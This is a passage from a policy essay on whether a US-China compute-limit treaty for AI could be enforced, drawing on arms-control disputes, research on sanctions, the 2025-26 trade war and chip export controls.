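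Withdrawing from a treaty is also hard to call a punishment when the injured country wants to be free of the limit. By 2019 the United States wanted intermediate-range missiles to counter China. An American president who disliked a compute limit might similarly welcome proof that China had broken it.

The radar case went differently because the United States kept to the ABM Treaty instead of building a prohibited radar of its own. It withheld its signature on START, which Gorbachev wanted. He would not have given up the radar for START if the radar could have won the Cold War. To enforce a compute limit the same way, the United States or China would need to have something that the other wanted more than it wanted to exceed the limit.

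Time is also a problem. The ABM Treaty's negotiators could tolerate a six-year dispute because they had chosen to control something that took nearly that long to build. The equivalent for AI would be to limit the chips themselves, but the MIRI draft leaves most of them in place.

Podvig and Woolf write that negotiators normally designed the nuclear treaties to withstand a significant violation and leave time for a response. Each side had thousands of warheads, so a few extra missiles changed little. A compute limit would have no such margin if a single training run above the ceiling could produce a decisive advantage or a system that nobody could control.

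### Did governments look away?

Dodge's study for the National Institute for Public Policy gives a harsher explanation for this record. She argues that democratic governments present a treaty as a success, so admitting that the other side is cheating would mean admitting that they had failed to make their voters safer. Instead, she says, they play down the evidence, consult for years and keep observing the limits themselves. Keith Payne, who co-founded the institute, writes in the study's foreword that Washington protects the process of arms control at the expense of its substance.

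Her clearest example comes from before the nuclear age. When British officials questioned the size of the German battleship *Bismarck* in the 1930s, an Admiralty planner who had helped negotiate the naval agreement with Germany answered that Britain's main safeguard was the "good faith of the signatories". The ship was about 19 percent heavier than Germany had declared.

Podvig and Woolf, who are much friendlier to arms control, describe a case that fits the charge even better. START prohibited either side from adding warheads to an existing type of missile, and a new type had to be substantially different from the old ones. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M missile with several warheads and called it a new type, the RS-24. This would normally have been a violation, and it allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have kept in service. The United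 States apparently decided not to object. The two sides agreed Russia would mark the new launchers with paint and attach a red box to the missile's container so that inspectors could tell the two types apart.

The INF dispute also gives the charge some support. According to a *New York Times* report in January 2014, Russia had begun testing the missile by 2008, and American officials had considered it a compliance problem by the end of 2011. They did not raise it with Moscow until 2013 or publicly accuse Russia until 2014.

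The radar does not fit the charge, because the Reagan administration complained within months of finding it and kept complaining. But Reagan distrusted the treaties he had inherited and had little to lose by announcing that one of them was failing. This suggests that leaders who negotiate compute limits might be the slowest to report that the other side has broken them, which is another reason to have the technical body publish basic facts automatically.

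Dodge's argument is weaker on what a firmer government would have achieved. If American pressure had little to do with the Soviet decision to dismantle the radar, as she claims, it is unclear why more pressure would have worked elsewhere. Her proposals are mostly about preparing for failure. She wants Congress to require each administration to say in advance how it would respond to likely violations, though she concedes this could not bind later governments. She also wants the United States to rebuild its capacity to make nuclear weapons so that it can respond faster. The equivalent for AI would be to keep chips and researchers ready to restart large training runs, which would shorten the enforcer's own breakout time and give its rival a reason to do the same.

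Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the Reagan administration, argued more broadly in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992) and later work that countries need arms control because they are hostile to each other, and that the same hostility prevents it from working. He thought that once relations improve enough for a treaty to succeed, the treaty no longer matters much. In Dodge's summary, Gray held that arms control is either impossible or unimportant.

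Defenders of the treaties can point out that the INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, and that about twenty years passed before Russia began testing the 9M729. START cut the number of warheads on long-range missiles and bombers by close to half. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 today. A treaty that holds for twenty years and then fails is still useful, particularly if its members used the time well. The same would be true of an AI treaty if safety research made progress during the pause.

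Gray has a partial answer to this. Podvig and Woolf acknowledge that most experts think the INF Treaty and START resulted from better relations between the superpowers, rather than causing them. They also say that some earlier treaties merely confirmed what both sides already planned. By 1972, for instance, both governments had concluded that missile defences were expensive and did not work well.

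His claim that rivals cannot make agreements that matter is harder to defend. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the treaties of the 1960s and early 1970s while still deeply hostile, partly because both feared that a crisis over Germany or the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries could drag them into a war. Fear of superintelligence could lead to a treaty in the same way if both governments came to share it. But the 1963 test ban still allowed underground tests, and both countries went on improving their weapons, whereas a compute limit as strict as MIRI's would require both governments to stop AI development covered by the limit.

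## Could economic sanctions make either country comply?

Gorbachev gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar partly because Washington was withholding a treaty that he wanted. Economic sanctions apply similar pressure by cutting a country off from goods, markets or finance until it changes its policy. Under the MIRI draft, parties are expected to try sanctions before sabotage or force. Governments have long used sanctions, but mostly against countries much weaker than the United States or China.

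### How often sanctions change policy

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues compiled the database behind most research on economic sanctions, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007). Their 1990 edition covered 115 cases since 1914. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. By this measure, sanctions worked in 40 cases, or about 34 percent.

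Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes and accepted five. He counted a case only if the target conceded a significant part of what the other side demanded and he found no better explanation for the concession. In 18 cases he concluded that force had decided the outcome. Rhodesia's white minority government, for example, withstood sanctions for ten years with little trouble and gave way only when a guerrilla war turned against it. He rejected eight more cases because the target made no meaningful concession, six because they were not economic sanctions, and three because the evidence was unclear.

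Much of the disagreement about sanctions is over how much credit they deserve when the target also faces force. The 1956 Suez crisis matters most because two permanent members of the Security Council gave way. Hufbauer and colleagues credit American economic pressure with getting Britain and France out of Egypt. Pape credits a Soviet threat of nuclear attack and cites evidence that the British prime minister mainly feared a nuclear war. Many historians give more weight to a run on the pound, which Washington refused to help stop. If they are right, economic pressure can halt a major power's war within days. But Britain and France were allies that relied on the United States for money and defence, and the United States and China don't rely on each other in that way.

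Most of the 40 cases also cost the target little. In half of them, the target lost no more than 0.6 percent of its national income, by figures that Pape reproduces. A government may give up something minor to avoid even a small loss, but it would not regard a lead in AI as minor. A later table on Cato Unbound, an online journal, extends the record to 2014 and gives the same overall success rate of about a third. Sanctions stopped a foreign military adventure in four of ten attempts before 1970 and in none of the ten between 1970 and 2014.

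These averages are rough. Elliott, who helped compile the database, warns in *Economic Sanctions and US Power* that the cases vary so much that generalising from them is difficult. But Pape's explanation for the failures applies to strong countries. Nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than obey foreigners, and a competent government can find substitutes for what it loses or shift the burden onto people with little power.

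### Threats that nobody had to carry out

The counts above cover mostly sanctions that governments imposed. If a target believes a threat of sanctions and expects them to cost more than the disputed policy is worth to it, it gives in and no sanctions follow. If the policy is worth more to it than the sanctions would cost, it refuses and the sanctions begin. The counts therefore include mainly targets that had already decided to put up with sanctions. This selection effect makes sanctions look weaker than they are.

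Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, examined 195 disputes in which the United States threatened or imposed sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards or the environment. American law sets out a formal procedure for these disputes, so even threats that were never carried out left a record. The United States imposed no sanctions in 69 percent of cases, and the target made significant concessions in two-thirds of those. When the United States did impose sanctions, they succeeded in 42 percent of cases.

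Security disputes seem to be harder. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, examined 625 threats of sanctions between 1945 and 2005, including threats in political and military disputes. The target gave in, at least partly, in 134 cases. Countries imposed sanctions after 285 of the other 491 threats, and 93 of those sanctions succeeded. Counted in Drezner's way, 39 percent of the disputes that ended without sanctions were successes, against 33 percent of those in which sanctions began, so threats did only slightly better. In the paper's main tests, threats were less likely to work when the aim was to prevent military action, settle a territorial dispute or stop arms supplies.

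Drezner suggests that rivals are especially stubborn because a country that expects more conflict with the sanctioning state fears that conceding now will weaken it in the next dispute. Washington and Beijing would both have this fear. He mentions one success against a great power. In 1990 the Bush administration linked approval of a Soviet trade agreement to Gorbachev's promise not to intervene militarily in Lithuania, but the following January Soviet troops killed more than a dozen civilians in the Lithuanian capital.

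The political scientist Nick Miller found a similar pattern with nuclear weapons. According to *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), sanctions since the late 1970s have failed to halt nuclear programmes already under way but have discouraged other countries from starting one. His thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, finds this deterrent effect among states that depend on the United States, and finds that the threat of sanctions can also stop an existing programme if such a state had underestimated the risk of them.

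For a compute limit, this means sanctions would have most of their effect before a violation. A government that had already begun a prohibited run would probably have planned for them, and would change its mind only if they turned out worse than it expected. Sanctions are also slow compared with a training run that might last a month. In December 1990 Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably force Iraq out of Kuwait, but that past cases suggested this would take one to two years.

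### Russia since 2014

Russia, another nuclear power with a veto in the Security Council, has been under Western sanctions for more than a decade. After it annexed Crimea in March 2014 and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, the United States and the European Union stopped its large state banks from borrowing long-term in Western markets and stopped selling it certain oil technology. Russia responded by banning most Western food. In 2015 the International Monetary Fund estimated that the sanctions and the food ban would at first reduce Russian output by 1 to 1.5 percent. Falling oil prices did more damage, and Russia kept Crimea.

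The sanctions may have discouraged Russia from taking more of Ukraine at the time, as their supporters argue, but the effect did not last. Over the winter of 2021–22, American and European leaders publicly threatened far heavier sanctions. The threat was specific and most of the world's rich countries backed it, but Russia invaded in February anyway.

The sanctions that followed were among the heaviest ever placed on a large economy. Western governments froze about 300 billion dollars of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut major banks off from the SWIFT payment messaging system and banned exports of advanced chips. In December 2022 the EU stopped buying most Russian oil shipped by sea. In April 2022 the IMF had forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5 percent that year. It shrank by less than 2 percent, then grew by about 4 percent in each of the next two years as the government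 spent heavily on the war. But by the end of 2024 the central bank had raised interest rates to 21 percent to control inflation, and growth in 2025 was only about 1 percent.

Russia found other customers. India got about 2 percent of its imported oil from Russia before the war and more than a third by 2023. China's trade with Russia rose from about 147 billion dollars in 2021 to about 245 billion in 2024, and middlemen in Hong Kong, Turkey and Central Asia sent Russia many of the chips it could no longer buy directly. At the end of 2025, Russia was still fighting and held about a fifth of Ukraine.

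China's economy is more than eight times the size of Russia's, so sanctions on it would cost other countries much more. But while Russia could turn to China, China would have no comparable partner unless the United States or Europe kept trading with it, so much would depend on whether the coalition held together.

### The American and Chinese trade war

The trade war that began in 2025 is the closest case, because the two countries that would lead a compute agreement used economic pressure on each other. Its aims were mainly commercial, and Pape leaves such disputes out of his count because both governments mostly compare sums of money. The trade war is still the best evidence of how much economic harm each country can do to the other and how soon each gives way.

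In December 2024, the Biden administration tightened its limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China retaliated by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and weapons. If the United States answered a compute violation with more chip controls, it could expect similar retaliation.

President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods in February and March 2025, blaming China for the trade in fentanyl, an opioid that has killed many Americans. He raised them again in April, along with tariffs on most other countries. China matched the April increase and began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in cars, missiles and electronics. Within a week, the new tariffs had reached 145 percent on Chinese goods and 125 percent on American goods.

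The licences gave China an advantage that tariffs could not, because China refined 91 percent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford shut a Chicago factory for a week in May. In Geneva on 12 May, the two governments cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days. Washington soon complained that Beijing was still holding back magnets, and stopped sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts to China. In London in June, China agreed to speed up the licences and the United States agreed to lift its restrictions on those sales.

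The cycle repeated that autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its export blacklist to companies majority-owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China announced controls on more rare earths, and on foreign products containing even small amounts of them. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff from 1 November. He and Xi agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (Hindustan Times, 2025) reported the White House's account of the terms.

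| | Dropped or suspended | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The threatened 100 percent tariff, half of the 20 percent fentanyl tariff, the new blacklist rule and port fees on Chinese ships | Tariffs that Trump put at about 47 percent overall, and limits on the most advanced AI chips |
| China | The October rare-earth controls, the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, investigations of American chip companies and port fees on American ships | Licensing for the seven rare earths, and a ban on sales for American military use |

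The White House said that China also promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year for three years, and that it would issue general licences that in effect removed the April controls as well. But Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) reported that those controls stayed in place and that new suppliers would take years to start production. Several analysts thought China had done better from the deal. One of them, cited in Reporter.gr's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία με ερωτηματικά*, a Greek summary of a CNBC report, said that China's rare-earth controls and soybean boycott had pressed the United States into lowering its tariffs.

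Washington then lost its quickest way to raise tariffs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind most of Trump's new tariffs did not authorize tariffs, so his administration had to turn to other laws.

In November 2026 the two governments extended the truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. Days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, the United States tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced AI chips in overseas data centres. China said this violated the leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). On 24 November, after the summit, China extended its suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January. The next day the United States announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity.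 A Chinese spokesman replied that China "reserves the right to take necessary measures", according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals to US* (2026).

Both countries gave way under pressure, sometimes quickly. The Geneva deal came only 38 days after China imposed its first rare-earth licensing requirements. But they mostly gave up measures they had recently imposed to apply pressure, and neither abandoned a policy it considered important to its security. The United States kept its chip controls and later tightened them, and China kept the power to withhold rare earths. To comply with a compute limit, a violator would have to give up something much closer to these security policies than to the recent pressure measures.

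The trade war also hurt China less than American officials had hoped. Its exports to the United States fell by about a fifth in 2025, but it sold more to other countries, so its total exports grew and its trade surplus passed a trillion dollars for the first time. American companies had no comparable alternative to China for magnets.

### Have the two countries kept their trade agreements?

Critics of an AI treaty doubt that economic penalties could make China comply. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements while using its national power to prevent others from enforcing them. Chinese companies gain access to foreign markets, where courts uphold treaties, and Beijing protects its own market. Dodge and Hochberg expect the same of a compute agreement, with American companies obeying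 the limits and Chinese companies ignoring them.

Their main example is Lucent, once a leading American maker of telephone equipment, which declined as Chinese competitors grew. This is weak evidence about treaties in general, because it concerns only one company, and Lucent had also lent heavily to customers who went bankrupt when the telecoms boom ended in 2001. China's purchases of American goods support the argument better. In January 2020 China promised to buy an additional 200 billion dollars' worth over two years, but it bought less than 60 percent of the total it had agreed to. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary was again urging China to "fully and immediately" carry out its Busan promises.

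China answers that Washington is the one breaking its word, citing the new chip rules and recent American sanctions on two Chinese companies. Rulings by the World Trade Organization (WTO), which judges trade disputes between its members, give this answer some support. The WTO ruled in 2014 that China's limits on rare-earth exports broke WTO rules, and China abolished the export quotas the next year. In 2020 a WTO panel ruled against the tariffs that Trump had imposed on China in his first term. The United States appealed, but the WTO's appeals body could not hear the case because Washington had been blocking the appointment of its judges.

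China's compliance in 2015 was limited, since it now restricts rare earths through licences that it justifies on security grounds. But the American record does not fit the claim that the rule of law would make the United States obey a treaty. American law gives WTO rulings no direct effect, so the 2020 ruling did not remove the tariffs. When the Supreme Court struck down the later tariffs, it was enforcing an American statute. Congress could reliably bind American companies to a compute limit by writing it into law, but it could also repeal that law.

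### Who would sanction the United States?

If the United States broke the limit, China would be the obvious enforcer, but few other countries would want to join it. The dollar is on one side of nearly nine in ten currency trades, and almost every large bank needs access to dollars, so Washington can punish foreign companies that defy its wishes. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, European governments passed rules against complying with the renewed American sanctions and created a special channel for payments to Iran. Most large European companies left Iran anyway, and the channel handled a single transaction.

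America's allies also depend on it for defence. In July 2025 the EU accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most of its exports, although it had prepared retaliation against about 93 billion euros of American goods. Since the EU did not retaliate to protect its own exports, it is unlikely to sanction America over a training run unless its leaders believe the run endangers Europeans.

The closest example of a coalition sanctioning the United States is the Arab oil producers' embargo of 1973, which aimed to change American policy towards Israel. Hufbauer and colleagues counted it as a success, but Pape counts it as a failure because the United States refused the demands and the producers gave up. The embargo cost the United States and the Netherlands, its other main target, about 0.4 percent of national income.

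Financial markets may put more pressure on an American president than any foreign government can. On 9 April 2025, after investors sold US government bonds heavily, Trump suspended most of his new tariffs on countries other than China for 90 days. China could try to cause a similar sell-off by selling the roughly $700 billion of US government debt it holds, but that would also lower the value of the bonds it had not yet sold.

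A coalition against China would be easier to form. The United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Britain together buy roughly two-fifths of China's exports. Sanctions also seem to work better when countries impose them together. According to figures on Cato Unbound, sanctions that the United States imposed alone between 1970 and 2014 succeeded in 11 of 54 cases, or 20 percent, while those it imposed with others succeeded in 25 of 57, or 44 percent. Part of the difference may be that other countries prefer to join when the target is weak. In 2025 the United States was raising tariffs on most of its potential partners against China, which gave them less reason to make sacrifices on its behalf.

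Enforcement would therefore be unequal. China would risk sanctions from many countries if it broke the limit, while the United States would mainly risk sanctions from China. China could reasonably ask for something in return before it signed, such as a reserve of chips or a larger say in inspections.

### Penalties agreed in advance

The best proposal for sanctions would try to avoid these weaknesses. Each party would write into its own law that certain facts, such as the expulsion of inspectors, automatically trigger penalties on the violator's AI companies. Foreign customers would have to stop buying those companies' services, and foreign investors would have to withdraw. Because no leader would have to choose between punishing a rival and protecting a summit, the penalty would be more likely to be imposed (a higher e in the earlier formula). Narrow penalties would also cost the enforcers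 less than a general embargo, so more countries might agree to them.

There is evidence that making sanctions automatic helps. The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014) quotes Miller's argument that the automatic American sanctions adopted after India's 1974 nuclear test have deterred states that depend on the United States. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) credits laws that Congress began passing in the 1970s with making American threats more believable.

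But governments can escape the commitments they make in these laws. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme in 1979, then exempted it in 1981 because it wanted help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 triggered automatic sanctions, but Congress let the president waive many of them within months. President George W. Bush lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when the United States again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. China matters to the United States in far more ways than Pakistan did, so the pressure for a waiver would be stronger. Miller's finding also concerns dependent states, and neither great power is dependent in his sense.

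Sanctions aimed at companies have a poor record. A separate CNAS article (2019) reports that broad trade and financial sanctions meaningfully change the target's behaviour about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for narrower ones, such as bans on luxury goods or on dealing with one industry. AI companies might be better targets than most, because they need foreign revenue to pay for their data centres and could lobby their government to keep the limit. Sanctioning them would help most if the companies themselves wanted the prohibited run. A government that had ordered the run could make up their losses, and a classified military laboratory would have no foreign customers to lose.

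Sanctions could also leave companies in other countries unable to obey both sides. China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets it seize assets and refuse visas in response to foreign sanctions. If Washington ordered a German bank to stop dealing with a Chinese AI company, Beijing could punish the bank for obeying. An agreement could require both powers to give up such laws in advance, but a government that was breaking the compute limit would probably break that promise too.

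Sanctions also have to end when the violator complies. CNAS argues that Washington has weakened its threats by continuing to punish countries that had taken steps to limit their nuclear programmes, including Iraq, Iran and Libya. A compute agreement could promise to lift sanctions once inspectors had returned and the violator had surrendered the chips it used. That would work if the training run was unfinished, but after a finished run the violator might still have a hidden copy of the model, and the other parties would have to lift the sanctions anyway or keep them in place indefinitely.

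## Could cutting off chips and chipmaking tools stop a violator?

A supply cutoff tries to make a violation impossible by denying the violator hardware, while general sanctions make it expensive. Few industries look as vulnerable to a cutoff as AI chipmaking, because one or two companies dominate several steps of production. The United States has exploited this against China since October 2022, giving us four years of evidence about what a cutoff does to a great power.

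### Who makes AI chips

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. A factory first prints the processor's circuits on silicon, using ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines for the finest layers. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and the memory on one base. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates both printing and advanced packaging, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. Notes to the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website suggest that just two or three factories can run the manufacturing process used for most AI chips.

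| Step | Main suppliers | China's own capacity | Capacity inside the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and AMD (US) | Huawei and several smaller companies | Most of the leading designers |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | None in commercial use | ASML's light-source plant in California |
| Advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, without EUV machines | TSMC's Arizona plant and Intel |
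| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Some | Some, mostly Intel's |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT, a late starter | Micron, which makes most of its HBM in Asia |

Washington can direct much of this chain even though most of it lies abroad. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* explains that the October 2022 American rules cover foreign goods made with certain American technology, software or equipment, and restrict what American citizens may do for Chinese chipmakers. TSMC, Samsung and ASML depend on American technology. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted exports of some older equipment.

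Foreign companies obey American rules quickly. Within days of a new rule in November 2026, TSMC and Samsung halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for American licences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. China has no comparable authority over foreign chip companies, though it can withhold rare earths that their suppliers need.

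### Would any country cut off the United States?

Nvidia's chips come mainly from Taiwan, and American factories could not replace them quickly. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Blackwell wafer made at TSMC's Arizona plant, but the packaging still took place in Taiwan. If Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all refused to supply American companies, most of the growth in American AI computing would probably stop within months.

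Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are all unlikely to cut off the United States if it violates an agreement. Taiwan relies on American weapons and would want American help if China attacked, so joining China in enforcing an agreement would mean acting against its protector. South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. The United States could also retaliate within the chip industry, since TSMC and Samsung use American machines and design software, and ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in California.

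China could also put pressure on these countries. It accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, and Samsung and SK Hynix both run large memory factories there. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. But dropping a measure against China does a small American ally much less harm than imposing one on the United States would.

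These governments might be more willing to cut off the United States if they believed that an American training run endangered their own people. Even then, American companies already own most of the world's leading AI chips and could keep using them. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would cut the United States off from Taiwanese chips without anyone's consent, but it would be an act of war and would stop China's own imports of those chips. In practice, then, the United States could cut off China's supply, but China could hardly do the same in return.

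### Four years of export controls

The October 2022 rules stopped American companies from selling China their most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said shortly before that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Nvidia designed weaker chips for China, and Washington banned their sale there in October 2023. Nvidia then designed an even weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 the United States also restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is used in AI chips.

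Many chips reached China anyway. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips had arrived through grey markets and that Huawei had used front companies to buy more than two million chips from TSMC. The first figure is hard to interpret because Nvidia made its downgraded chips to sell to China legally. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* repeated an unsubstantiated claim by unnamed sources that smugglers had diverted 1.5 million Nvidia chips. If the claim is right, Epoch AI's figure of 1.12 million leading chips in China is too low. That is possible, because Epoch AI could not link millions of other chips to a known large owner.

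The United States partly reversed course in December 2025, when President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip two generations behind its newest. Under the terms that took effect in January, the Commerce Department would judge each sale separately, and total shipments to China could not exceed half of those to American customers (Tang and Tran, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). The chips also had to pass through a laboratory in the United States so that Washington could collect a 25 percent tariff. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that China could buy nearly a million H200s on these terms, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories would make in 2026.

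Beijing then held the sales back. It had reportedly told customs officers to refuse the chips, but in late January it approved 400,000 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit*. By mid-May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. A source quoted in Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) said buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that "very few" had shipped, Shepardson and Freifeld reported.

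ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200 chips in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the Chinese mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold 2.4 billion dollars' worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter. HotHardware puts the price of an H200 at 30,000 to 40,000 dollars, so those sales amount to 60,000 to 80,000 chips. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*).

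The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records that week. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that between December and May sellers had asked to export 3.4 million AI chips and the government had approved 879,868. By the estimate above, China received fewer than a tenth of that number in Nvidia's best quarter. Some buyers found the American licence conditions too restrictive, which explains part of the gap. But according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed "a paucity of orders from the Chinese", who were trying to build their own chips.

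### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model without importing chips by renting them in another country's data centre. The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the centre gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

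That limit is loose by the standards of the MIRI draft. At the cautious speed used earlier, a Chinese company could still rent 750 H100s and pass MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP on the same chips would take more than ten years.

The rule had immediate effects. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a 150-million-dollar lease of Nvidia chips in Indonesia, Korea JoongAng Daily reports, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, warned that the restrictions could slow Chinese models in the short term. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Rented computing is the only part of a violator's capacity that another government can cut off once it is in use, because the machines are outside the violator's country.

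The rule also affected companies that are not competing in AI. It requires factories to treat chips made with processes of 16 nanometres or less as controlled unless the designer can show otherwise, and Tom's Hardware reports that such chips go into phones, televisions and cars. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for designers in countries such as Israel. A cutoff triggered by an agreement would need the consent of governments whose companies face this kind of disruption.

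### What the controls slowed and what they did not change

China makes far fewer AI chips than it would like. In June 2025 Kessler estimated that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend chip in 2026. An estimate cited by Tang and Tran implies fewer than half a million comparable chips from all Chinese factories. These figures may count different things, but even the highest is far below the millions Nvidia sells each year. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it must print fine circuits in several passes, which lowers its output. Chinese companies are also short of HBM. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips.

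The gap in AI models is much smaller, about seven months by the estimate Finke cites. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips troubled him more than a lack of money. DeepSeek still built competitive models, using what CSIS describes as a mix of chips bought before the bans, permitted imports and smuggled hardware. The controls probably widened the American lead, but nobody can say by how much, because American companies have also spent far more on computing.

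The controls are weaker evidence on whether a cutoff can change a government's policy, because Washington did not offer to lift its main limits if China changed its AI programme. Sullivan described the goal as preserving a lead and made no demand that Beijing could meet. In 2025 the two governments traded some controls for others. American officials linked the return of H20 sales to supplies of Chinese rare-earth magnets, and under the Busan truce Washington suspended its new blacklist rule while China suspended its latest rare-earth controls. But Washington did not ask China to limit its AI development in either bargain. A cutoff in response to a compute violation would come with that demand, so China's continued AI development since 2022 does not show that such a cutoff would fail.

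A better test came in April 2018, when the United States banned American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that had broken sanctions on Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within a month. In June it agreed to pay a billion dollars, replace its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by Washington, and the United States lifted the ban in July. ZTE could not build its products without American parts, and the Chinese government gave up little when the company complied.

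Huawei, which Beijing considered far more important, reacted differently. The United States cut it off from TSMC in 2020, and Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter the following year, but in August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. A government that had ordered a prohibited training run would presumably support its AI developers as Beijing supported Huawei.

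American policy has also been erratic. In 2025 the Trump administration banned H20 sales and allowed them again within months. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler pressed his staff in 2026 to approve H200 sales faster, but the administration tightened the wider rules in November. A Chinese leader deciding whether to cheat might reasonably expect a cutoff to end with the next trade deal.

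### New chips and old chips

Even a perfect cutoff stops only new chips. A country that already owns enough chips for a prohibited training run can complete it during the cutoff, so the value of a cutoff depends on how fast the existing chips wear out and how many more the violator needs.

Owners mostly replace AI chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, so a country under embargo, with no newer ones to buy, has less reason to retire its old ones. The notes on the If Anyone Builds It website put the life of an AI chip at "only a few years", but that describes companies that can buy better ones. Tang and Tran point out that American data centres are already retiring H200s, which China could still use to train advanced models.

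Meta's data from training Llama 3 give a rough idea of how often AI chips fail. Over 54 days, faulty chips or their memory interrupted training on 16,384 H100s about 220 times, a rate of about 9 faults per 100 chips per year. A country under embargo would have fewer spare parts than Meta for repairs and replacements, but it would probably still lose less than 9 percent of its chips a year, because many faults do not destroy a chip.

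Suppose all 1.12 million of China's chips performed like H100s and failed at that rate with no replacements. Suppose also that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, and that China kept up with them.

| Years after the cutoff | Chips still working | Time to train a model that would need 10^27 FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 million | 26 days |
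| 1 | 1.02 million | 9 days |
| 3 | 0.84 million | 30 hours |
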